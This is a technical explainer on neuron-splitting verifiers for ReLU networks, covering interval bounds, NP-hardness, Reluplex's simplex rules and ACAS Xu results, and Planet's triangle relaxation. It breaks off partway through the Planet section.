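# Neuron-splitting verifiers for ReLU networks: Reluplex, Planet and Neurify, and the bounding methods that followed

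## What a verifier must decide, and why it splits neurons

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated condition on every input in a given region. Testing cannot do this, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and no finite test set can cover them. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region and a condition, and tries to return either a proof that the condition holds or an input that violates it.

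Each neuron in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with fixed weights, and adds a constant, the bias. This gives a number z, the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. Only the max is nonlinear, so over any set of inputs for which each neuron's z stays on one side of zero, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to reason about. Neuron-splitting verifiers therefore divide the problem into cases according to which side of zero each neuron's z lies on. Reluplex and Planet, both from 2017, and Neurify, from 2018, were among the first tools to make this work on networks of practical interest. Many later verifiers still split neurons but compute bounds for each case with far less computation.

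### The task and its negation

The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2020) writes the problem as an implication: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. Both sets have linear descriptions. X is usually a box, with lower and upper limits on each input, and Y is usually defined by linear inequalities on the outputs.

Local robustness is the standard example. Suppose a classifier labels an image x₀ correctly, and let ε be the largest permitted change to any one pixel. X is the set of images that differ from x₀ by at most ε in every pixel, and Y is the set of outputs in which the correct label scores higher than every other label. A proof establishes that no change to x₀ within this limit alters its label, but it doesn't cover other images or larger changes.

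To check that a condition holds for every input, verifiers of this family search for a violation and try to show that none exists. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes this search as a minimization. For a condition c·y ≥ b, where y is the output vector, the verifier appends a linear neuron that computes c·y − b and finds its minimum over X. The condition holds if the minimum is zero or more; otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Robustness with ten classes requires nine such comparisons, one for each wrong label. A user can run nine searches or combine the comparisons in one network by adding layers that take a maximum.

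Only the sign of the minimum matters. A verifier that shows the minimum is at least 0.01 has finished, even if the true minimum is 5. Much of the later progress in the field comes from not needing the exact minimum, since a crude lower bound takes much less computation.

Because a verifier searches for a violation, SAT means that the constraints describing a violation have a solution and the property fails, while UNSAT means that they have none and the property holds. The common file format VNN-LIB, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes, uses SAT and UNSAT the same way. A user who writes the desired property into the file instead of its negation will learn only whether some allowed input satisfies the property, not whether all of them do.

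### Phases, cases and a small example

A network with two neurons is enough to show every method in this family at work:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1].

Neuron a has pre-activation x, and neuron c has pre-activation x − 0.5. The property to prove is f(x) ≥ −0.1. A graph of f shows that it is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and stays there. Its true range is [0, 0.5], so the property holds with a margin of 0.1. We can't graph a network with hundreds of neurons this way, so a verifier has to prove the property from the weights.

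Each ReLU has two phases: active, where z ≥ 0 and the output equals z, and inactive, where z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. The two agree at z = 0. Fixing the phase replaces the max with one linear inequality and one linear equation (Sälzer and Lange, 2021, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*). Once every phase is fixed, adding the constraints on the input and the constraint that describes a violation gives a linear program (LP), the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints. LPs can be solved in polynomial time.

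The two neurons of the example have four combinations of phases:

| Neuron a | Neuron c | Inputs x that fit | f(x) on those inputs | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 |
| active | active | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

No row allows a value below −0.1, so the four rows together are a proof. The last row is empty because no x satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5.

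With n neurons of unknown phase there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear program. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier may not have to examine them all. In the example, making a inactive forces c to be inactive too, so a verifier that splits on a first never examines the empty row. In a larger network, if the first ten choices contradict each other, the verifier can discard every combination that contains them. How many cases remain depends on the order of the splits and on how early the verifier detects that a case can be ruled out. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the naive approach of handing every either-or choice to a general solver shows its exponential worst case in practice and works only for very small networks.

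### Interval bounds

Many neurons need no split at all, because no input in the region takes them across zero. The cheapest way to identify such neurons is interval arithmetic. Suppose each output k of the previous layer lies between l_k and u_k. A neuron with weights w_k and bias b then has a pre-activation of at least

Σ (w_k · l_k over positive weights) + Σ (w_k · u_k over negative weights) + b,

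and the upper bound follows by exchanging l_k and u_k. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives bounds on the neuron's output, which feed the next layer. The calculation starts from the input box and goes through the network once.

Let l and u be the resulting lower and upper bounds on a neuron's pre-activation. The neuron is active on the whole region if l ≥ 0 and inactive on the whole region if u ≤ 0. If l < 0 < u, its phase is still undecided and the neuron is called unstable. Only unstable neurons count toward the exponent n in 2ⁿ.

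In the running example, a has pre-activation bounds [−1, 1] and c has [−1.5, 0.5], so both are unstable. Their outputs lie in [0, 1] and [0, 0.5]. Subtraction gives f a lower bound of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1. The property needs a lower bound of −0.1, so these interval bounds do not prove it.

The bounds do not disprove the property either. The value −0.5 combines the smallest output of a, which occurs when x ≤ 0, with the largest output of c, which occurs at x = 1, and no single input produces both. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two neurons share an input, and in a deep network the resulting looseness builds up from layer to layer. Loose bounds fail to prove the property, and they also leave some stable neurons marked as unstable, which adds cases to the search. The later methods use tighter approximations, starting with Planet's linear relaxation.

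A smaller input region can leave far fewer neurons to split. If x runs only from 0.2 to 1, neuron a has bounds [0.2, 1] and is always active, so only c needs splitting. If x runs from 0.6 to 1, both neurons are active and the network is linear on the whole region. This is one reason a verifier can easily answer a robustness question about a tiny neighbourhood but fail to answer a question about a wide operating range on the same network.

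### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always finds a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Liu and colleagues define completeness as never returning "unknown" and reporting only real violations. They list termination as a separate requirement.

Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete, and on the running example it has to return "unknown". Reporting a violation based on the −0.5 would be a false alarm, the term Urban and Miné (2021) use in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* for a tool's rejection of a correct program. Splitting into phases and solving a linear program for each case is both sound and complete. Complete methods can take longer to run because they may have to go through exponentially many cases, whereas an incomplete method can use a relaxation that takes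 polynomial time.

Claims of soundness are often conditional. Urban and Miné point out that a tool may be sound only for an idealised version of the program, such as one that computes with exact real numbers when the actual software uses floating-point arithmetic. This matters to anyone who relies on a reported proof, because the proof may not hold for the software they run.

### Why the worst case is hard

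A cleverer algorithm almost certainly could not avoid the case split in general. Katz and colleagues argue in an appendix that the search for a violating input is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

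Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", each with three true/false variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. The proof turns any such formula into a ReLU network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Small subnetworks, or gadgets, play the part of the logical operations:

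- NOT computes 1 − x.
- OR computes 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)). If all three inputs are 0, the result is 0. If one, two or three of them are 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is exactly 1.
- AND adds up the outputs of the n clauses, and the condition on the network's output requires the sum to equal n.

With inputs restricted to 0 and 1, the network can meet the output condition exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. But linear input constraints that allow both 0 and 1 also allow every value between them, and fractional inputs break the construction. If every input is 0.5, each clause sums to 1.5, each OR gadget outputs 1, and every formula appears satisfiable.

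Katz and colleagues therefore attach a further gadget to each input. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and the output condition requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. This is meant to force x to within ε of 0 or 1, but the gadget as printed in 2017 does not do so. Sälzer and Lange (2022) observe in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* that its output lies between 0 and ε for every x in [0, 1], so the requirement excludes nothing. The all-halves input, for example, satisfies it because the gadget outputs 0 at x = 0.5.

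One easy repair is to require an output of at least ε/2, which happens only when x is within ε/2 of 0 or 1. The clause outputs are then slightly inexact, so the final condition becomes a sum of at least n(1 − ε/2). For ε below 2/(n + 3), a single false clause still brings the sum below that threshold. Sälzer and Lange prefer an exact gadget, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

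Sälzer and Lange also close a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues use the violating input as the certificate, but don't show that it can be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the phases as the certificate. They guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive, then solve the linear program that remains. This is the neuron-splitting strategy, except that the phases are guessed rather than searched for. The difficulty lies in finding the right phases, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit.

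Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output and, in another construction, with weights and biases limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds that the running time of brute-force enumeration scales with the number of inputs essentially as well as any algorithm's can. These results all concern the worst case. Trained networks are not constructed to encode 3-SAT formulas, and solvers for NP-complete problems routinely do well on instances that arise in practice.

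Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once. Deciding whether the property holds for every input is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes is coNP-complete. No comparably short certificate is known for a property that holds, and a splitting verifier's evidence may be as long as its list of cases.

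### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, gave the early tools a realistic target. It advises the aircraft whether to turn, using a table of scores that its designers computed in advance. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table holds 600 million numbers, one for each of five advisories in 120 million situations. Even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, the table takes up more than 2 GB. That is too large for certified avionics hardware, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. A neural network trained to approximate the table needs a tiny fraction of the space.

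The version that became the benchmark is a set of 45 networks, which Katz and colleagues put at under 3 MB in total. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers.

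Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad advisory between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties to prove. Property 3 concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both at high speed. For these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. A network violates the property if, for some input in this range, the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than each of the other four. These four linear inequalities must hold together, so one search per network covers them. Property 7 allows nearly the full range of distances, angles and speeds, and Reluplex timed out on it.

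Verifiers before 2017 could handle only much smaller networks. Katz and colleagues cite dedicated tools that could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The best known, by Pulina and Tacchella, replaced smooth activation functions with piecewise linear approximations and passed the result to an SMT solver, a program that combines true/false search with a solver for a theory such as linear arithmetic. Other researchers had considered only regions so small that no ReLU changed phase, which reduces the problem to one linear program but excludes any input near a phase boundary. The ACAS Xu networks have at least fifteen times as many neurons as those earlier tools could handle, and the properties cover regions in which many of the neurons are unstable.

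## Reluplex: repairing violated ReLUs with the simplex method

Reluplex scaled to the ACAS Xu networks by delaying case splits. It first ignores the ReLUs and looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. It then repairs neurons whose outputs do not equal the ReLU of their inputs, one at a time, and splits a neuron only after several repairs have failed. The name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the classic method for solving linear programs, which performs most of the computation.

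### The simplex method

The simplex method decides whether a set of linear equations has a solution in which every variable stays within its bounds. It stores a current value, a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each variable, together with a set of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of the non-basic variables:

xᵢ = Σ Tᵢⱼ · xⱼ, summed over the non-basic variables xⱼ.

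The current values satisfy these equations at every step, but they may violate bounds. The method removes the violations one by one.

If a non-basic variable xⱼ is out of bounds, simplex changes its value directly, which is called an update. When xⱼ changes by δ, every basic variable xᵢ changes by Tᵢⱼ · δ. The equations remain true, but some basic variables may leave their bounds.

An equation determines the value of each basic variable xᵢ, so simplex cannot update xᵢ directly. To change it, simplex first performs a pivot. It picks a non-basic variable xⱼ from the same equation, solves the equation for xⱼ, and substitutes the result into the other equations. This makes xᵢ non-basic and xⱼ basic without changing any values. Simplex can then update xᵢ to a value within its bounds, and xⱼ changes so that the equation still holds. Simplex only picks an xⱼ with slack, meaning that xⱼ can move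 in the required direction without immediately leaving its own bounds. The update may still move xⱼ past a bound, and a later step then has to correct it.

The method stops in one of two ways. If every variable is within its bounds, the answer is SAT and the current values are a solution. If some basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can move to bring it back, the answer is UNSAT. For example, if y = p + q must be at least 3 but p and q are both at their upper bound of 1, y cannot exceed 2.

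Reluplex omits the second phase of textbook simplex, which optimises an objective, because it only has to determine whether a violation exists. Poorly chosen pivots can make simplex repeat the same steps forever, but standard selection rules, such as Bland's rule, prevent this.

### Two variables for each neuron

A ReLU does not fit into a tableau, because it isn't linear. Katz and colleagues therefore give each neuron v two variables. The backward variable vᵇ is the pre-activation, and the equations tie it to the previous layer. The forward variable vᶠ is the neuron's output, which enters the equations of the next layer. No equation connects vᵇ to vᶠ. Reluplex keeps a separate list of the pairs and lets vᶠ = max(0, vᵇ) fail for a while, just as simplex lets a bound fail for a while. It adds four rules to those of simplex:

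- **Update_b** changes the backward variable to match the forward one. It applies if vᵇ is non-basic and vᶠ is not negative.
- **Update_f** changes the forward variable to max(0, vᵇ). It applies if vᶠ is non-basic.
- **PivotForRelu** makes a basic variable of a pair non-basic, so that one of the two updates can apply. Unlike an ordinary pivot, it does not require slack.
- **ReluSplit** replaces the problem by two subproblems, one with vᵇ ≥ 0 and one with vᵇ ≤ 0. It applies only to unstable neurons.

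Reluplex returns SAT when every variable is within its bounds and every pair matches. The values then describe a real run of the network, and the input in that run is a counterexample. It returns UNSAT when the linear constraints of every subproblem have no solution. This is a valid proof because the linear constraints allow everything the network can do and more, which *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) calls an over-approximation. If they have no solution, neither does the original problem.

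The 2017 split rule is incomplete because it restricts only vᵇ. In the inactive case vᶠ can still be positive, and a solution of the linear part may not be a real run of the network. In the 2022 journal version, Katz and colleagues complete the rule by adding the equation vᶠ = vᵇ in the active case and setting vᶠ to 0 in the inactive case. Current solvers of this type avoid the extra equation by including auxiliary variables in the encoding from the start, so that a split only changes bounds. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that this improves performance in practice.

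### A query that needs no split

Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. The hidden neurons have pre-activations x and −x, and y is the sum of their outputs. The query is whether some x in [0, 1] gives a y in [0.5, 1].

The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, but the equations in its tableau give ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. The error does not affect the result because the query allows only inputs of at least 0, where |x| equals x.

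To put the network into a tableau, the solver introduces one extra variable per equation and restricts it to the value 0:

- s₁ = v₁ᵇ − x
- s₂ = v₂ᵇ + x
- s₃ = y − v₁ᶠ − v₂ᶠ

At the start, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are basic and every variable is 0. The forward variables have a lower bound of 0, and the backward variables have no bounds. The search then runs as follows.

| Step | Values other than 0 afterwards | Still wrong |
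|---|---|---|
| Start | none | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y to 0.5 | y = 0.5, s₃ = 0.5 | s₃ must be 0 |
| Pivot s₃ with v₁ᶠ, update s₃ to 0 | y = 0.5, v₁ᶠ = 0.5 | v₁ᶠ = 0.5 but v₁ᵇ = 0 |
| Update_b: v₁ᵇ becomes 0.5 | y, v₁ᶠ, v₁ᵇ and s₁, all 0.5 | s₁ must be 0 |
| Pivot s₁ with x, update s₁ to 0 | y, v₁ᶠ, v₁ᵇ, x and s₂, all 0.5 | s₂ must be 0 |
| Pivot s₂ with v₂ᵇ, update s₂ to 0 | y, v₁ᶠ, v₁ᵇ and x, all 0.5; v₂ᵇ = −0.5 | nothing |

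The second neuron has pre-activation −0.5 and output 0, so it also satisfies its ReLU constraint. The solver returns SAT with x = 0.5 without splitting. Katz's (2018) lecture slides, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, show the same run and list every variable after each step.

The run was short partly because of a lucky pivot. When s₃ had to return to 0, the solver could have exchanged it with v₂ᶠ instead of v₁ᶠ. Then v₂ᶠ would be 0.5 and v₂ᵇ would be 0, and Update_b would raise v₂ᵇ to 0.5. That would make s₂ = v₂ᵇ + x too large. Since x is already at its lower bound of 0, simplex would have to lower v₂ᵇ back to 0, which would bring back the same ReLU violation. Repairing v₂ᵇ again would repeat this loop, because v₂ᵇ = −x cannot be positive when x lies in [0, 1]. The solver can leave the loop by changing v₂ᶠ instead, or by splitting the neuron.

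### When to repair and when to split

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, condenses the procedure into a short loop:

1. Run simplex on the linear constraints. If they have no solution, return UNSAT.
2. If the values found also satisfy every ReLU, return SAT.
3. Otherwise pick a neuron whose pair disagrees, pivot if necessary, and change one of its two variables to match the other.
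4. If the solver has now picked this neuron more than a set number of times and it is still unstable, split it and run the whole procedure on both cases.
5. Go back to step 1.

The solver repairs a ReLU only when all variables are within their bounds. Without the limit in step 4, it could repeat a loop like the one above forever. But if the limit were zero, the solver would split every neuron it touched and approach the 2ⁿ cases of the naive method. Katz and colleagues split a neuron once the count of its repairs and repair pivots reached 5, a number they found by experiment. Any fixed limit guarantees that the search ends, provided that the simplex steps between repairs also end, because the network has finitely many neurons to split.

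Reluplex would still need far too many splits if each one settled only a single neuron, so it settles many others by tightening bounds. In each tableau equation, interval arithmetic uses the bounds of the variables on the right to bound the basic variable on the left. Because pivoting rearranges the equations, a bound on the output can also restrict a hidden neuron or an input, whereas a forward pass carries bounds only from the inputs towards the output. A neuron is active in every remaining solution if the new bounds make vᵇ or vᶠ strictly positive, and inactive if they make vᵇ zero or negative. In the small network above, v₂ᵇ = −x lies between −1 and 0, so tightening settles the second neuron before the solver can enter the loop.

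Tightening bounds takes time, and general simplex solvers do it sparingly. After every pivot, Katz and colleagues tighten the bounds of the variable that just entered the basis, and once every few thousand pivots they tighten those of the whole tableau. They report that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds often fixed all the others. For an ACAS Xu network, that means about 30 splits on one path of the search instead of 300.

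Sometimes tightening leaves a variable with a lower bound above its upper bound. The current combination of phases is then impossible, and the solver has to undo a split, or may be able to undo several at once. Suppose the solver finds a contradiction after eight nested splits, but the contradiction already follows from split 5. The other cases of splits 6, 7 and 8 would run into the same contradiction, so the solver jumps straight back to split 5. SAT and SMT solvers had long used this technique, known as back-jumping.

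An appendix describes a shortcut for cases where the lower bound of vᵇ is a tiny negative number. The solver can raise the bound to 0 and treat the neuron as active. Any counterexample it then finds is real, but an UNSAT answer doesn't prove that the original problem is unsatisfiable, because the excluded values might contain a counterexample. The implementation also uses floating-point arithmetic, with safeguards that limit round-off errors but don't eliminate them.

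### The running example without a split

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1] needed four cases in the first section. Reluplex can prove f(x) ≥ −0.1 without splitting either neuron. In its variables, the network is

aᵇ = x, cᵇ = x − 0.5, f = aᶠ − cᶠ,

with aᶠ in [0, 1] and cᶠ in [0, 0.5] from interval arithmetic. The solver searches for a violation, so it adds the constraint f ≤ −0.1.

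The linear part alone still allows aᶠ = 0 and cᶠ = 0.5, which gives f = −0.5, the same loose value as before. With x = 0, for example, every bound and equation holds, and only the c pair disagrees, since cᵇ is −0.5 and cᶠ is 0.5. A solver without bound tightening would start repairing that pair.

Tightening starts from the violation and works backwards:

1. The output equation gives cᶠ = aᶠ − f. Since aᶠ ≥ 0 and f ≤ −0.1, cᶠ is at least 0.1.
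2. A positive output means that c is active, so cᵇ = cᶠ ≥ 0.1.
3. Since x = cᵇ + 0.5, x is at least 0.6.
4. Then aᵇ ≥ 0.6, so a is active too and aᶠ ≥ 0.6.
5. Now f = aᶠ − cᶠ is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which contradicts f ≤ −0.1.

The answer is UNSAT, so the property holds. With both neurons active, the equations give exactly f = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The forward pass could not prove the property because it never used the constraint f ≤ −0.1. That constraint forces c to be active, and the rest of the proof follows from c being active.

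A different property on the same network shows why the solver should not rely on bounds alone. Suppose the user wants to prove f(x) ≤ 0.6. A violation has f ≥ 0.6, which forces aᶠ ≥ 0.6, so a is active, x ≥ 0.6 and c is active as well. The bounds do not yet contradict each other. Each further round of tightening cuts 0.1 from both ends of the range of x, and the contradiction appears in the third round. For the property f(x) ≤ 0.51, each round cuts only 0.01 from each end, and the solver needs about 25 rounds. Simplex avoids these rounds because, once both phases are known, the tableau contains aᶠ = x and cᶠ = x − 0.5, and substitution gives f = 0.5 immediately. This is a reason to alternate between the two methods, using bound tightening to find the phases and simplex to work out what follows from them.

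### Comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on GLPK, an open-source LP solver, and first compared it with five general tools: the SMT solvers CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi. For Gurobi, they encoded the ReLUs as a mixed-integer program (MIP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each tool had four hours for each of eight simple queries on two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks. Each query tested whether one output could reach a given value, and in all eight it could.

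| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 | Time per solved query (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is much slower than floating point. Gurobi's logs show that it was very fast whenever it could answer without a case split and timed out whenever it had to split.

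The comparison supports only a narrow conclusion. All eight queries had solutions, so none tested how well the tools prove that no violation exists, which is the harder and more important task. Gurobi was also at a disadvantage because its encoding used the same very large constant for every ReLU instead of separate bounds for each neuron. The section on mixed-integer encodings explains how much this choice matters.

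### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The main experiment included proofs. For each of the ten properties, Reluplex searched for a violation on one or more of the 45 networks. Each table row gives the total time and number of splits across its networks. Depth is the largest number of nested splits for each network, averaged over the networks in the row.

| Property | Networks and result | Time (seconds) | Depth | Splits |
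|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proved | 394,517 | 47 | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | 4 timed out | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 proved | 463 | 55 | 88,388 |
| 2 | 35 violated | 82,419 | 44 | 284,515 |
| 3 | 42 proved | 28,156 | 22 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 proved | 12,475 | 21 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 proved | 19,355 | 46 | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 proved | 180,288 | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 timed out | – | – | – |
| 8 | 1 violated | 40,102 | 69 | 116,697 |
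| 9 | 1 proved | 99,634 | 48 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 proved | 19,944 | 49 | 88,520 |

Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours, or 2.7 hours per network. Properties 3 and 4, which require the system not to advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead, took about 11 and 5 minutes per network. Property 6, which requires the system to advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is sufficiently distant, took 50 hours on a single network.

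Two properties were false. Property 2 covers the same situations as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real defect. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network advised something else, contradicting the lookup table it was meant to approximate. There had already been signs of the discrepancy in simulations, and the designers planned to retrain the network.

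The split counts are far smaller than 2³⁰⁰. The networks in the first row needed about 37,000 splits each, while a full tree of depth 47 would have about 10¹⁴ leaves. The depths are also consistent with the report that only a minority of the neurons need a split, although 44 to 69 nested splits are well above 10% of the 300 neurons.

In nearly every row, Reluplex averaged only 2 to 4 splits per second, because each split led to many pivots on a large tableau. The single proof of property 2 averaged 190, but its split count or its time may be a misprint. At a few splits per second, a search that needs a million splits takes days, so a faster way to bound each subproblem would help as much as a smaller tree.

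### Robustness and the size of the region

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one ACAS Xu network. For five arbitrary inputs, they checked whether changing each input value by at most ε could alter the advisory. Times are in seconds.

| Input | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAT, 135 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 24 | UNSAT, 609 | UNSAT, 57 |
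| 2 | UNSAT, 5,880 | UNSAT, 1,167 | UNSAT, 285 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 5 |
| 3 | UNSAT, 863 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 1 |
| 4 | SAT, 2 | SAT, 977 | SAT, 1,168 | UNSAT, 656 | UNSAT, 7 |
| 5 | UNSAT, 14,560 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 6 |

A user can narrow down the largest safe ε by repeating the query with different values. For input 4, it lies between 0.025 and 0.05. Input 5 is robust at every tested radius, but a tenfold increase in ε multiplied the proof time by about 2,400.

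*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) compares local robustness with global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs in a region receive similar scores. A global query needs two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLUs. It also covers a larger region, which leaves more neurons unstable, as in the running example. At the time, Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

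Besides size, a small margin makes a property hard to prove, because the solver has to split further before its bounds are tight enough to discard a case. The same paper fixes the radius at 0.018 and tests whether any score can change by a given amount. For one input, a score could change by 0.02 but not by 0.03. Proving that 0.03 was impossible took 38,161 seconds on one machine, whereas the proofs for the other four inputs took at most 1,479 seconds each.

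Five machines working in parallel cut that proof to 9,145 seconds. They cut the search for the change of 0.02 from 7,548 seconds to 785. A speedup of more than five times is possible here because a search can stop as soon as one machine finds a violation, while a proof must wait for every part to finish.

### What a failing run looks like

On hard queries, Reluplex repairs the same neurons repeatedly. Simplex satisfies the linear constraints, a ReLU repair breaks one of them, and the next simplex steps undo the repair. When a neuron reaches the limit of five repairs, the solver splits it. If the new bounds fix few other neurons as active or inactive, the splits go deeper and the run times out without showing whether the property is true.

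Property 7, the clearest case, requires that one network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Its input region covers distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, every angle and heading, and speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second for both aircraft. Property 3, which Reluplex proved on all 42 networks it applies to, involves networks of the same size but restricts the distance to an interval 300 feet wide and the angle to the intruder to about 3.4 degrees on either side. A user with a query like property 7 can divide the region into smaller boxes and verify each separately, but this requires many more queries.

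Network size still limits even recent extensions of Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Reluplex to the fully connected layers of a convolutional image classifier and converts the resulting counterexamples back into images. The method can still handle only smaller networks, and its proofs cover changes to the extracted features rather than to the image itself.

Successors to Reluplex, such as Marabou, still solve the linear part first and split only when they must. They also put more effort into tightening bounds, because the search never has to split a neuron whose bounds fix its phase. The original tableau could be much tighter. While a neuron is unstable, no linear constraint connects vᵇ to vᶠ, so simplex can choose an output of 0.5 for a neuron whose pre-activation is −0.5, as it did in the running example. The solver corrects the mismatch only afterwards,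 through repairs, tighter bounds or a split.

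## Planet: a linear approximation and a search over phases

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the verifier Planet. Planet ties each neuron's output to its pre-activation with linear constraints from the start, whereas Reluplex repairs mismatched outputs. These constraints exclude many impossible combinations before any search. A SAT solver, which looks for true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions, then proposes phases for the neurons, and an LP solver checks whether those phases still allow a violation.

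### The triangle relaxation

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation z between l < 0 and u > 0, and let d be its output. Plotted against z, the output follows two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Linear constraints cannot describe this bent line exactly, because a linear constraint that holds at two points also holds everywhere between them. The smallest region they can describe is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its sides give three constraints:

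- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ z
- d ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third constraint keeps the output d on or below the straight line between the two ends of the graph, so d ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Reluplex has only the constant limit d ≤ u instead. The fraction (z − l)/(u − l) is 1 at z = u and less than 1 for every smaller z, so the triangle's limit is tighter everywhere except at z = u, where the two are equal. At z = l, the triangle forces the output to be 0, whereas d ≤ u still allows any output up to u.

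The triangle is loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to −lu/(u − l). For bounds of −1 and 1 this maximum error is 0.5, and halving both bounds halves it. Tighter bounds on a neuron's input therefore shrink its triangle, which in turn tightens the bounds for later layers.

In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], let d_a and d_c be the outputs of the two neurons. Their pre-activation bounds are [−1, 1] and [−1.5, 0.5], so the upper sides of the triangles are

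d_a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and d_c ≤ (x + 1)/4.

The smallest f combines the lowest d_a with the highest d_c, which gives max(0, x) − (x + 1)/4. This expression falls until x = 0 and rises afterwards, so its minimum is −0.25. This bound is tighter than the −0.5 from interval arithmetic, but the true minimum is 0, and the bound is still too loose to prove the property f(x) ≥ −0.1.

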